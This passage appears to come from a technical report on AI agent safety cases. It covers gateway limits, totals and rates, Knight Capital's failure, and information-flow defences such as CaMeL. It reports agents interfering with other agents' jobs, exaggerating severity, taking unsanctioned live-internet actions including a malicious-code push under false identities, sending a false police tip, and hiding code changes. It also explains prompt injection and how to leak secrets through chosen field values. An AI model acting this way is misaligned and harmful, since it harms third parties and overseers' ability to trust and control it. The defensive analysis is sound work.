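The researchers then added one sentence of scope to each request. For example, one sentence let the agent delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user named alex and to one component. On the same recorded actions, the checkers approved 8%–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67%–92%, and blocked fewer authorized ones. When the agents reran the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

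Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the reference answers, so the sentences were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the ownership restriction before anything went wrong. The benchmark's original requests are also deliberately ambiguous about scope, which raises the number of errors they lead to.

A gateway could enforce those sentences as static limits if it can look up a file's environment, owner and component in a trusted record. Static limits would also block out-of-scope actions even when the damage looks small, whereas Codex's checker kept approving some of them after the scope was explicit. In one test, the checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them.

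### Agents that share a system

Kanchi's experiments put two agents on a shared system for building and releasing software. Each agent was assigned one release in writing, but its role let it cancel or restart the other's jobs. The study varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether the list of available actions showed those against the other agent, and whether it also stated what the agent stood to gain from them. The tools and permissions stayed the same.

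When the list left out the actions against the other agent, none of the three models in this experiment used them, though the tools remained available. When the list included them and the agents competed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 20 of 52 runs. It interfered in all 52 when the gain was also stated. The permissions were the same in every condition, so a reviewer couldn't have predicted from them alone whether a model would interfere.

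In a second environment, a queue of security incidents, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each interfered in none of 10 runs under the most tempting condition, compared with 9 of 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models' stated reasons were mostly about harm and fairness, and only about 28% were about whose job it was, so they might still take an unauthorized action that looked harmless.

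Kanchi then added a check that refused any action on an incident not assigned to the agent making the call. In 40 runs without the check, interference by Sonnet 4.5 had accompanied 15 avoidable missed deadlines. There was no interference and no missed deadline once the check was in place. But each agent could set the severity of its own incident, so the check couldn't stop an agent from exaggerating that severity to take a shared slot from the other agent. In one run that instead used a model to review each call, an exaggeration like this made the other agent miss its deadline. Approving the task therefore doesn't rule out harm, even when the permissions match the assignment exactly.

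### Internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

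No agent broke out of the test environment. In Anthropic's incidents, the internet connection was open by mistake, but AISI had opened its own connection deliberately so that agents could download tools, and had not told them to avoid other uses. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes this as an authority failure rather than a containment failure, because the agents could do more than anyone meant them to do. In this report's terms, AISI approved the class "use the internet" while thinking of the instance "download a tool", and the network settings did not record that purpose.

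The conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and errors in some prompts led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the errors don't fully explain what the agents did. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

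### The case for narrower grants

A defender of static limits can reply that in almost all of these examples somebody granted overly broad permissions. AISI could have allowed connections only to the sites that host the tools, and a gateway could have enforced the ownership rule in the file-deletion task. The remedy, on this view, is to grant each task only the permissions it needs and withdraw them when the task ends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to scope permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity.

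There is potentially much to gain from giving an agent only the access its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with an ordinary access token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. A token limited to that access would have prevented a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code.

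The grant has to limit more than which tools the agent can use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that least privilege also applies to the arguments of each call, how much data a tool returns, and the authority an agent passes on to another agent. For example, a grant that covers only one email tool is still broad if the agent can choose any recipient.

An expiring grant is a static limit if it ends at a fixed time, such as 5 p.m. It is a history-dependent limit if it ends after one use, or an hour after the agent first asks for it.

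Kanchi objects that permissions change slowly while assignments change by the hour, and that no organization reissues its access policies for every ticket. But the check in Kanchi's experiment did something close to reissuing them, by reading a record of who owned each incident. It made no calls to a model and added no delay. The experiment's records were unusually clean, but a gateway can apply the same kind of rule wherever a company's ticket system already records who owns what. The defender's reply is right for tasks that somebody can define in advance, in terms a gateway can check.

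### When nobody knows the task in advance

A general-purpose assistant receives its task as a sentence from a user, so something has to turn that sentence into permissions. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a small language model on this, using 600 example tasks from a fictional company and 15 types of permission. Noyan measured the total exposure from the permissions granted, weighting dangerous ones more heavily. Compared with granting every permission, limiting each agent to its department's role reduced exposure by 27.9%. Also limiting it to the permissions the model chose for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

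The model also made many errors. At its standard setting, it withheld a permission that the task needed in 21% of cases and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Noyan had set a 10% limit on withheld permissions in advance, and no setting met it. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the model wrongly removed. Tuning may not fix these errors, since *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a separate study in which leading models omitted permissions that a task required and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. An attacker who can alter the task description can also obtain broader permissions.

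Often the task description doesn't settle whether an action is approved. An agent fixing a failed build may discover halfway through that it also needs to change a second repository. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) uses pairs of office tasks in which the same request is authorized in one version and forbidden in the other, depending on a fact in the company's records. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient must confirm that the company has verified the recipient before opening the confidential bank details. The best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly in 59.8% of pairs. In the forbidden versions, 78.3% of violations came from reading protected records too early. On a separate set of tasks with protected records, naming the required checks raised success to between 97% and 100%.

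Some of these checks can move into the gateway. If the verification status is in a database that the agent can't edit, a static limit can block the release of bank details when the recipient is unverified. *Trident* (2026) applies this idea to details that emerge during the run. A person writes templates in advance, such as one that allows a single payment to a vendor on file. When an email reveals which vendor to pay, the system looks up the account in trusted vendor records and fills it into the template. A language model chooses among the templates and may tighten them, for instance by lowering the maximum payment, but can't write a new one or loosen an existing one. The system still needs a record of past payments to enforce the template's limit of one payment.

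Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible scheme, which nobody has yet tested. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within limits set by its owner. Borrowing gets harder as the agent accumulates power or asks repeatedly, and some combinations of permissions are never allowed. These rules depend on what the agent has held before, so the scheme is a runtime control.

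In all such designs, a reviewer needs to know who or what chose the narrower grant. If a person wrote it, or software derived it by a fixed rule from records the agent can't change, the safety case can rely on it. If a language model chose it, the person approved only the outer boundary, and the worst permitted trace must include everything the model could have granted. In Noyan's system, that boundary is the department's role, which removes 27.9% of the exposure. The rest of the reduction depends on how well a model interprets a sentence, so a safety case that relies on it needs evidence about that model.

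The other possibility is to ask the user when something new comes up. Agents are poor judges of when to do this. All ten models that Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A gateway can ask instead, by holding any call outside the current grant until the user replies. The user then approves that specific call, provided they read the request before agreeing. But this approval happens during the run, so the safety case has to show that the approval step works.

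## Check the harm from many actions and from bad timing

Even if the approver would accept the worst single action in every class, a static limit doesn't control how many actions the agent takes or when it takes them, so the worst permitted trace can still do far more harm than anyone would tolerate.

### Many acceptable actions

Let *b* be the most harm that one permitted action can do, and *n* the number of actions in the run. If the harms simply add up, then

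**H(t) ≤ n × b.**

A static limit caps the harm per action, *b*, but not the number of actions, *n*, because the gateway treats the thousandth request the same as the first. Total harm can also exceed the sum of the individual harms when one action makes another worse, but the sum alone is enough to defeat many safety cases.

Under Brooker's sample refund policy, *b* is $499 in whole dollars. An agent stuck in a loop, issuing one such refund a second, pays out $499 × 3,600, or $1,796,400, in an hour. The gateway checks each refund against the policy and correctly allows it.

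Sometimes the setting caps *n*. If an agent can cancel hotel bookings but not create them, it can cancel each booking only once, so a hotel with 300 bookings worth at most $200 each can lose at most $60,000. A reviewer can rely on such a cap after checking that no permitted tool lets the agent raise it. The sample refund policy has no such cap.

Tokens, requests and connection time can add up across many actions, just as money can. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that retries a failing tool all night and uses up its budget for tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for. AWS's gateway can now cap a user's requests, tokens and open connection time separately. All three caps are needed because a cap on requests would miss a long research session that holds a connection open while sending very little traffic.

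Volume also makes rare mistakes likely. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told a conference in December 2026 that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops gives about a 35% success rate (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The figure is nearer 37% (0.999^1,000), assuming that errors are independent. At that error rate, a thousand refunds by the refund agent would include one bad refund on average, which would cost up to $499. But a single cause, such as a software fault or a planted instruction, could make all thousand refunds bad and cost up to $499,000, a case that the bound n × b covers.

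### A daily total, and several agents

Suppose the retailer adds a rule limiting the agent to $20,000 in refunds a day. The runaway agent issues 40 refunds, worth $19,960, in its first 40 seconds. The gateway refuses the next one because it would bring the total to $20,459. The retailer loses at most $20,000 that day instead of nearly $1.8 million an hour, though customers owed a refund that afternoon will have to wait. If nobody looks into the refusals, the agent can do the same the next day, so the retailer could lose up to $140,000 in a week.

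The daily total limits the loss only if it covers everything that can spend the money. If the retailer runs ten agents and gives each its own $20,000 total, together they can lose $200,000 a day. If agents can also start other agents, each with a new total, the possible loss has no fixed limit.

Many stockbrokers face the same problem, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to limit each customer's total exposure and they send orders to several exchanges. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) allows a broker to split a $1,000,000 limit into five limits of $200,000, one for each exchange. If the customer uses less than the limit at one exchange, the broker may not add the unused amount to the limit at another. The retailer could likewise give ten agents $2,000 each, but a busy agent would have to stop at $2,000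 even if others had money left. A single shared total avoids this, provided every gateway checks and updates the same record before it allows a refund.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Small orders can add up quickly. On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software, which was not AI, kept sending orders after it should have stopped. The SEC order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure in detail.

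Knight's order router took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold all the shares requested. Power Peg, an old part of the router, used a counter of shares traded to stop sending child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

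In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were filled, but the router did not receive this information.

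Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. The average trade was roughly 100 shares and lost about $115, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have stopped very little. The total loss was not quite a simple sum of small, separate losses, because Knight's own trading also moved prices.

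Knight did have limits:

- A price cap blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which all 212 had, and it would not have stopped orders at ordinary prices anyway.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected that limit to the router, which carried on while Knight built up about $3.5 billion of net purchases in some stocks and $3.15 billion of net sales in others.
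- Some trading groups had limits on the positions they could hold, but these left out orders that were still waiting to trade.

Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and no firm-wide limit that would automatically block further orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, raised no alarm and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up but could not quickly tell where they came from.

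Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls the year before and concluded that the controls satisfied the SEC's rule. According to the SEC, the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A safety-case reviewer who tests every rule in the gateway but never calculates the worst permitted trace would make the same mistake.

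### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5 (the Market Access Rule), which had applied to Knight since July 2011. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

Most of the rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), concerns checks made before a trade. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Other checks stop customers from trading securities they aren't allowed to trade and keep unapproved people off the system.

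The checks on a single order's price or size, and on which securities a customer may trade, are static limits. The checks on totals, the checks over short periods and the search for duplicates are history-dependent limits. A broker that used only static limits would therefore break the rule.

The controls must be automatic and act before the order reaches the exchange. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rejects a "chase and cancel" design, which sends the bad order and immediately tries to cancel it, because the order might trade first. The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, since a customer who controlled them would be enforcing its own limits. A count that the agent can reset has the same weakness. In AWS's product, the agent can reset the count if it can start a new session.

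Besides limits that block orders, the rule requires that the broker's surveillance staff receive an immediate report after a trade. The SEC explains that these reports give the broker firmer figures for its exposure and help staff investigate or halt suspicious trading. Some post-trade checks, such as surveillance for fraud and manipulation, need not be immediate. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

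### A permitted action at the wrong time

The same tool call can be harmless at nine o'clock and harmful at noon. The gateway allows it both times unless its rule depends on the time or on something else that changed in between.

One cause is stale data. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data on Monday morning when it began quoting prices automatically, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The remedy included running the system only during market hours, which requires a clock, and stopping the quotes after a trade, which requires a record of trades.

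AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* addresses a similar risk at a fictional private bank, whose agent may trade only if it has looked up a market price within the last minute. The sample rule is stricter, allowing only 30 seconds. But as printed, it doesn't check that the price was for the stock being traded, so a recent price for one company would permit a trade in another.

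The gateway can avoid the problem for some facts by looking up the current value itself. Suppose the refund agent reads at nine that a parcel is lost, the courier delivers it at eleven, and the agent requests the refund at noon. A rule that checks the courier's record when the request arrives would refuse the refund, and it needs no memory of what the agent read earlier.

Permitted actions can cause harm when an agent takes them in the wrong order. Suppose an agent may copy files to an archive and may delete the originals. If it deletes the originals before copying them, the files are lost. A list of permitted actions allows either order. To enforce the right one, the gateway could record that the copy finished, or the archive could issue a signed receipt that the agent must attach to its deletion request. With a receipt, the gateway doesn't need to keep a record, but the agent could present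 an old receipt after the files have changed. The gateway would therefore have to check that the receipt matches the current version of the files.

A permission can also last longer than the reason for it. Suppose the retailer lets its agent refund late parcels without proof during a postal strike, and sets the permission to end on Friday night. If the strike ends on Tuesday night, the agent keeps the permission for three more days, and the retailer could lose another $60,000 under a $20,000 daily limit. Power Peg is a more extreme example, since it could still send orders nine years after Knight stopped using it.

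AWS gives the bank's agent two rules that follow the reason more closely. Any trade above $25,000 needs a human adviser's approval, and each approval covers one trade. After 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, the agent can still read data but can no longer trade or rebalance a portfolio.

### Requests that arrive together

A total can fail if several requests arrive before the first one finishes. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports an example from AWS in which an agent may transfer no more than $5,000 in total. It requests three transfers of $2,000 at almost the same moment, before any of them has gone through. The gateway evaluates them in turn:

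| Transfer | Completed so far | Requested so far, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $2,000 |
| Second | $0 | $4,000 |
| Third | $0 | $6,000 |

If the rule adds up completed transfers, the earlier total is zero at each check, so the gateway allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. If the rule adds up requests, the gateway allows the first two and denies the third.

The overrun can be much larger than $1,000. If the agent makes *r* requests a second and each takes *s* seconds to complete, about *r* × *s* requests are in progress at any time, and the rule counts none of them. If the payment system confirmed refunds only overnight, a whole day's refunds would go through before the total changed.

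The SEC had reached the same conclusion about stock orders in 2010, requiring brokers to measure exposure from "orders entered rather than executions obtained" because exposure builds up quickly in electronic markets. The drawback of counting requests is that a transfer that later fails still uses up part of the total. Some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders, so the SEC lets brokers discount waiting orders according to how likely they are to trade, provided the brokers keep checking that their estimates are accurate.

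The same problem can affect approvals. AWS's product documentation page *Authoring temporal policies* has a sample rule for limiting each approval to one transfer. The rule permits a transfer if none has *completed* since the last approval, so two transfers sent together could both use the same approval.

Counting requests is safe only if the gateway checks the total and adds the new amount in one step. Otherwise, two copies of the gateway could each read a total of $2,000, allow another $2,000 transfer, and record a new total of $4,000 when the true total is $6,000. AWS avoids this within a session by authorizing one request at a time.

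A reviewer should also check that a running total includes the right kind of event. The bank's agent is supposed to trade no more than $60,000 in a session, but the sample rule in AWS's post adds up an amount from price lookups instead of trades. A test with only trades would reveal the error, because the agent could exceed $60,000 without being refused.

### The loss before a stop

If no total applies, the loss continues until somebody or something stops the agent. Let *r* be the number of harmful actions per second, *b* the harm from each, *d₁* the time from the first harmful action until someone detects the problem, and *d₂* the time from detection until the actions actually cease. Then

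**loss before the stop = r × b × (d₁ + d₂).**

If the agent issues one $499 refund a second and the total delay before it is stopped is two minutes, the retailer loses $499 × 120, or $59,880. Two minutes would be quick for a person who has to notice an alarm, work out what is wrong and shut off the agent. The loss is still about three times the $20,000 that the daily limit would have allowed.

By the same formula, the longest delay that keeps the loss within the tolerable harm *h* is *h* ÷ (*r* × *b*). If the tolerable harm is $20,000 and refunds go out at one a second, that is 40 seconds, too short for any process that involves a person. If the gateway allows only one refund a minute, the longest delay becomes 40 minutes, and a two-minute delay costs about $1,000. A rate limit therefore gives people time to react, but it does not replace a limit on the total, because one refund a minute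 still adds up to $718,560 in a day.

The value of *r* should be the fastest rate at which the tool accepts calls, summed over every agent that can use it. An agent's usual pace is a poor guide because *r* has to cover cases where something has gone wrong. Knight's router averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second during its failure.

Detection can be the smaller part of the delay, as it was at Knight. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Staff noticed the growing positions at the open, yet the orders continued for about 45 minutes and cost about $10 million a minute on average. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started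 Power Peg on those servers too and increased *r*. A safety case that relies on stopping the agent needs a measured time from the first bad action to the last, and a decision in advance about who may disconnect the agent.

### Totals and rates are also set in advance

A defender of the argument from pre-authorization can reply that people also set expiry dates and limits on totals and rates in advance. If static limits on single actions are too weak, the retailer can write better rules and keep the rest of the argument.

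That reply is correct, and with a sound total the refund agent's losses have a bound that doesn't depend on the model at all. But the added rules are not all of the same kind, because the gateway needs different information to apply them:

| Rule | What the gateway needs besides the request |
|---|---|
| A refund must be below $500 | Nothing |
| No refunds after 5 p.m. on Friday | A clock |
| At most $20,000 of refunds a day | A clock and a record of earlier amounts |
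| At most one refund a minute | A clock and the time of the last refund |
| One trade for each approval | A record of approvals and the trades that used them |

An expiry date is still a static limit because the gateway can enforce it with only a clock, even if it has just restarted and has no record of the agent. To enforce a limit on a total or a rate, the enforcement point must keep a record of earlier actions.

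When a limit depends on a record of past actions, the reviewer also needs evidence that the record survives a restart, that the agent can't erase or reset it, and that the gateway refuses requests when it can't read it. According to InfoQ, AWS's history-dependent rules also require authenticated events and trusted timestamps. Knight's counter, a limit of this kind, stopped working when Knight moved it, and Knight didn't find out until seven years later.

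An expiry date avoids these difficulties, but it limits only how long the agent can act, not how much it can do in that time. At one $499 refund a second, a permission that lasts for a single eight-hour shift allows losses of $14,371,200. To cap losses at $20,000, some component has to keep track of the refunds, though it need not be the gateway. The retailer could pay refunds from a separate account that holds $20,000 and has no overdraft. The bank would then keep the record, and the gateway's rules could stay static.

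## Check what permitted actions can say and carry

A daily total works on refunds because dollar amounts can be summed, but text can't be limited that way. Suppose the refund agent may also email customers, and the gateway allows a message only if it goes to the address on the order, mentions no refund of $500 or more, and is among the first 200 that day. An email promising a customer free repairs for life can meet all three conditions.

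### What a rule on tool, recipient and amount leaves open

The text of an email is an argument of the tool call, so someone who approves the permission "may email the customer on the order" approves every text that fits in an email. A 64-character alphabet allows 64^1,000 different messages of 1,000 characters, and no approver will have thought of the worst of them.

Some of these messages are false. The agent can tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't. It can also write "delivered" in the record of a lost parcel, and a colleague who relies on that record will repeat the mistake.

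Other permitted actions send private data to someone who may receive email but not that data. The retailer's accountant is an approved recipient because accountants need invoices, but the same rule lets the agent attach the staff's medical notes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. An agent with a tool that only reads web pages can also leak data. It can include a password in the web address it requests, and whoever runs the site can then find the password in the server's log.

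A rule that lets the agent commit to one repository controls where the code goes, but the code may still leave out a password check. The gateway can't rule out such faults by reading the code, since what a program will do is undecidable in general. Agents may also conceal them. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, from experiments rather than real use, include one agent that hid a code change and another that mislabeled a transcript.

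In all these cases, the harm occurs when a person believes the message or a machine runs it. The harm H(t) therefore depends partly on people and machines outside the agent's system, and a reviewer has to make assumptions about them to set an upper bound.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes a case in which the only problem was a single message. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police.

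At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model submitted a tip in which it claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The page contained no description of the perpetrator. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

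According to Anthropic's account, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions barred logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but "did not rule out form submissions". No technical limit stopped the model from submitting the form either. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone at Anthropic had considered form submissions and accepted them, or had not thought of them.

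A false homicide tip is arguably destructive. But a gateway can't tell whether an action is "destructive", so that part of the instructions relied on the model's judgment of its own text. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but the police still received a false statement.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they first heard of it on October 7, and they called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam and never reached an investigator, for reasons that officials have not explained. Anthropic judges the real-world impact of the cases in its report to be minimal, and considers them much less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. But the impact of this case was small in large part because of a spam label that Anthropic did not control. A limit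 on message volume would not have prevented the harm, because one message was enough to cause it.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a second case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件*, relays more detail from The New York Times. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a mock government form. The mock form failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, and the model then submitted the real form on the real site, which its instructions had expressly forbidden. A gateway that allowed form submissions only to a list of test pages would have prevented both cases, whatever the instructions said.

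Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". This static limit compensates for a runtime control that the company doesn't yet trust.

### Templates, allowed values and typed fields

Less drastic static limits are possible when an agent's messages are mostly alike. The retailer can replace the general email tool with one that sends a fixed template: "We have refunded [amount] for order [number] because [reason]. The money will arrive by [date]." The agent fills in only the fields, and the gateway checks each one.

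| Part of the message | Static limit | What the agent still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One fixed template | Nothing |
| Reason | One of 8 allowed values | Which of the 8 |
| Date | A calendar date in the next 30 days | Which of the 30 |
| Amount | Filled in from the payment record | Nothing |

The date is a typed field, meaning it accepts only one kind of value. A calendar date can't hold a planted instruction or a customer's medical history. Reviewers should still check each field's type, because many tools declare fields as "text", which restricts almost nothing.

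The template rules out promises of free repairs, but the agent can still choose a false reason from the list, such as "item out of stock" when the item is in stock. If a trusted stock record exists, the gateway can check the reason against it or fill in the reason itself, which makes the statement as accurate as the record. The rule is still static in both cases. Where no record exists, as with "customer was polite on the phone", a short list only limits how wrong the agent can be.

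The drawback is that a customer with an unusual complaint gets a form letter. A retailer can accept this if it passes such complaints to a person, but a company whose agent negotiates contracts probably can't.

Templates help less with code. A template can restrict a change in a settings file to allowed values, such as 2 to 10 servers, but ordinary programming needs free text. The retailer can instead limit what the code affects by letting the agent commit only to a branch that no live system runs. Even the worst code then sits unused until somebody merges it, so the safety case needs evidence that whoever approves the merge reads the code. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, a volunteer did this job and refused to approve the agent's malicious code.

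### How much a restricted message can carry

Even a harmless-looking list of reasons can leak a secret. A choice between two values carries one bit of information, and a choice among *n* values carries log₂(*n*) bits. With 8 allowed reasons, each message can carry

**log₂(8) = 3 bits,**

and 100 messages can carry 300 bits. To use this channel, an attacker plants an instruction that assigns a three-digit binary number to each reason: "out of stock" means 000, "damaged in transit" means 001, and so on. The agent then picks its reasons to spell out the secret, and every message passes the gateway.

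A 16-digit card number takes a little over 53 bits, so 18 messages are enough to send it. A 256-bit encryption key takes 86 messages. Other fields add capacity. If the agent also chose the refund amount, in whole dollars from 1 to 499, that field alone would carry nearly 9 bits per refund, enough to send the key in 29 refunds.

These figures are upper limits. To reach them, the attacker has to see the messages, perhaps by placing many small orders, and the agent has to encode the secret without errors. But a safety case that claims not to depend on the agent's behavior has to use the upper limit. A single free-text email of 1,000 characters from a 64-character alphabet can carry 6,000 bits, 20 times as much as the hundred restricted messages together.

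A cap on the number of messages slows the leak. At 10 messages a day, the encryption key takes nine days to leak instead of minutes, which gives staff time to change it. The cap is a history-dependent limit, like the limits on total refunds. But it doesn't protect short secrets. A four-digit PIN fits in five messages, and one message is enough to reveal whether a named employee is about to lose their job.

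When the gateway fills in a field from a record that the agent can't change, the field's capacity to carry extra information falls to zero. This also keeps the field accurate, so a reviewer should ask for it wherever such a record exists.

### Labels that follow the data

Researchers have revived information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, for agents that need free text. Software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and carries the label along when the data is copied or combined. The gateway can then check the labels against a rule for which data may reach which tools, without having to understand the text.

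Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, of Google and ETH Zurich, introduced one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025). Suppose an employee tells the retailer's agent to send a return form to the supplier named in today's meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees only the employee's request, never the notes. It writes a short program: read the notes, find the supplier's address, fetch the form, send the email.
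2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reads the notes, it labels them with their source and permitted readers.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the address from the notes. An instruction hidden in the notes can make this model return the wrong address, but can't make it send anything or add a step to the program.
4. The address inherits the label of the notes. The form has its own label, under which only the staff and this supplier may read it.
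5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter compares the recipient with the form's permitted readers. If an attacker has put another address in the notes, the recipient is not among them, and the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee.

The program's steps are fixed before any untrusted text enters, so a planted instruction can't add a tool call. The text could still change the data inside a legitimate call, and the labels deal with that danger.

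*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (May 2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a different approach, called Fides. Fides keeps the usual loop, in which the model reads each result before choosing its next action. It gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Combined data takes the stricter label of each kind. If one file is open to Ann, Bob and Carla and another to Bob, Carla and Dev, a summary of both is open only to Bob and Carla, and if either file is untrusted, so is the summary.

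In an ordinary agent, this rule soon stops useful work. The model's context contains everything it has read, so a single email from a stranger makes the whole context untrusted. A rule that reserves refunds for trusted contexts then blocks every later refund. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted content in variables. The model sees a variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the model needs a fact from inside, a separate model can read the text and reply in a restricted form, such as yes or no. This limits how much the stranger's text can influence what follows, just as restricting an action's allowed values limits what the action can carry.

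The researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and office work, with attacks planted in the data. In March 2025, CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 67% of the tasks with provable security. Their June revision reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Microsoft's team reported that hiding data in variables let an agent complete a wider range of tasks securely. Newer models would probably complete a different share of the tasks, but the security result should still hold because it comes from the interpreter and the rules.

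*Operationalizing CaMeL* (May 2025) examines what a company would need to use the system. It criticizes CaMeL's use of a subset of Python for its programs, because Python's dynamic types and error handling make information flows hard to analyze in advance. It points to FlowCaml, a language whose compiler can reject a forbidden flow before the program runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) showed that tracking labeled values misses disclosures whose pattern reveals a secret, even though no labeled value reaches the output.

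A person writes the label rules before the run, and the checks are deterministic. But the interpreter can label an email's contents only if it has tracked them since the agent read them. A label rule is therefore a history-dependent limit, and the safety case needs the same evidence for its tracking record as for the record behind a daily total. The safety case also needs evidence that somebody labeled the sources correctly. If the staff's medical notes are in a folder marked "open to suppliers", the interpreter will let the agent send them to a supplier.

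### What labels do not judge

A label records a statement's source and permitted readers, but not whether the statement is true. The CaMeL paper says its system does not stop an attacker from making an agent give its user a wrong summary of an email, because the attack doesn't send data anywhere it shouldn't go.

The Philadelphia tip would not have broken a secrecy rule either, because the model wrote it from a public page and it contained nothing confidential. A trust rule could have blocked the tip by refusing any form submission after the agent had read an untrusted page. But every page on the open web is untrusted, so this rule would in effect ban forms altogether, which a static limit does more simply because it needs no labels.

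Labels also give only partial protection against faulty code. They can keep a snippet from an unknown forum out of the payment system, but they don't prevent mistakes that the model makes on its own while working from trusted files. Labels can therefore replace a judgment about content with a check that a reviewer can verify for private data, but someone or something still has to assess the content itself for false statements and faulty code.

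### Classifiers that read the text

A classifier is a model that reads a proposed message and estimates whether it is harmful. It can assess free text, for which templates are too narrow and labels don't capture the meaning. Developers already use classifiers to block actions as well as flag them. In August 2026, Anthropic described one that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

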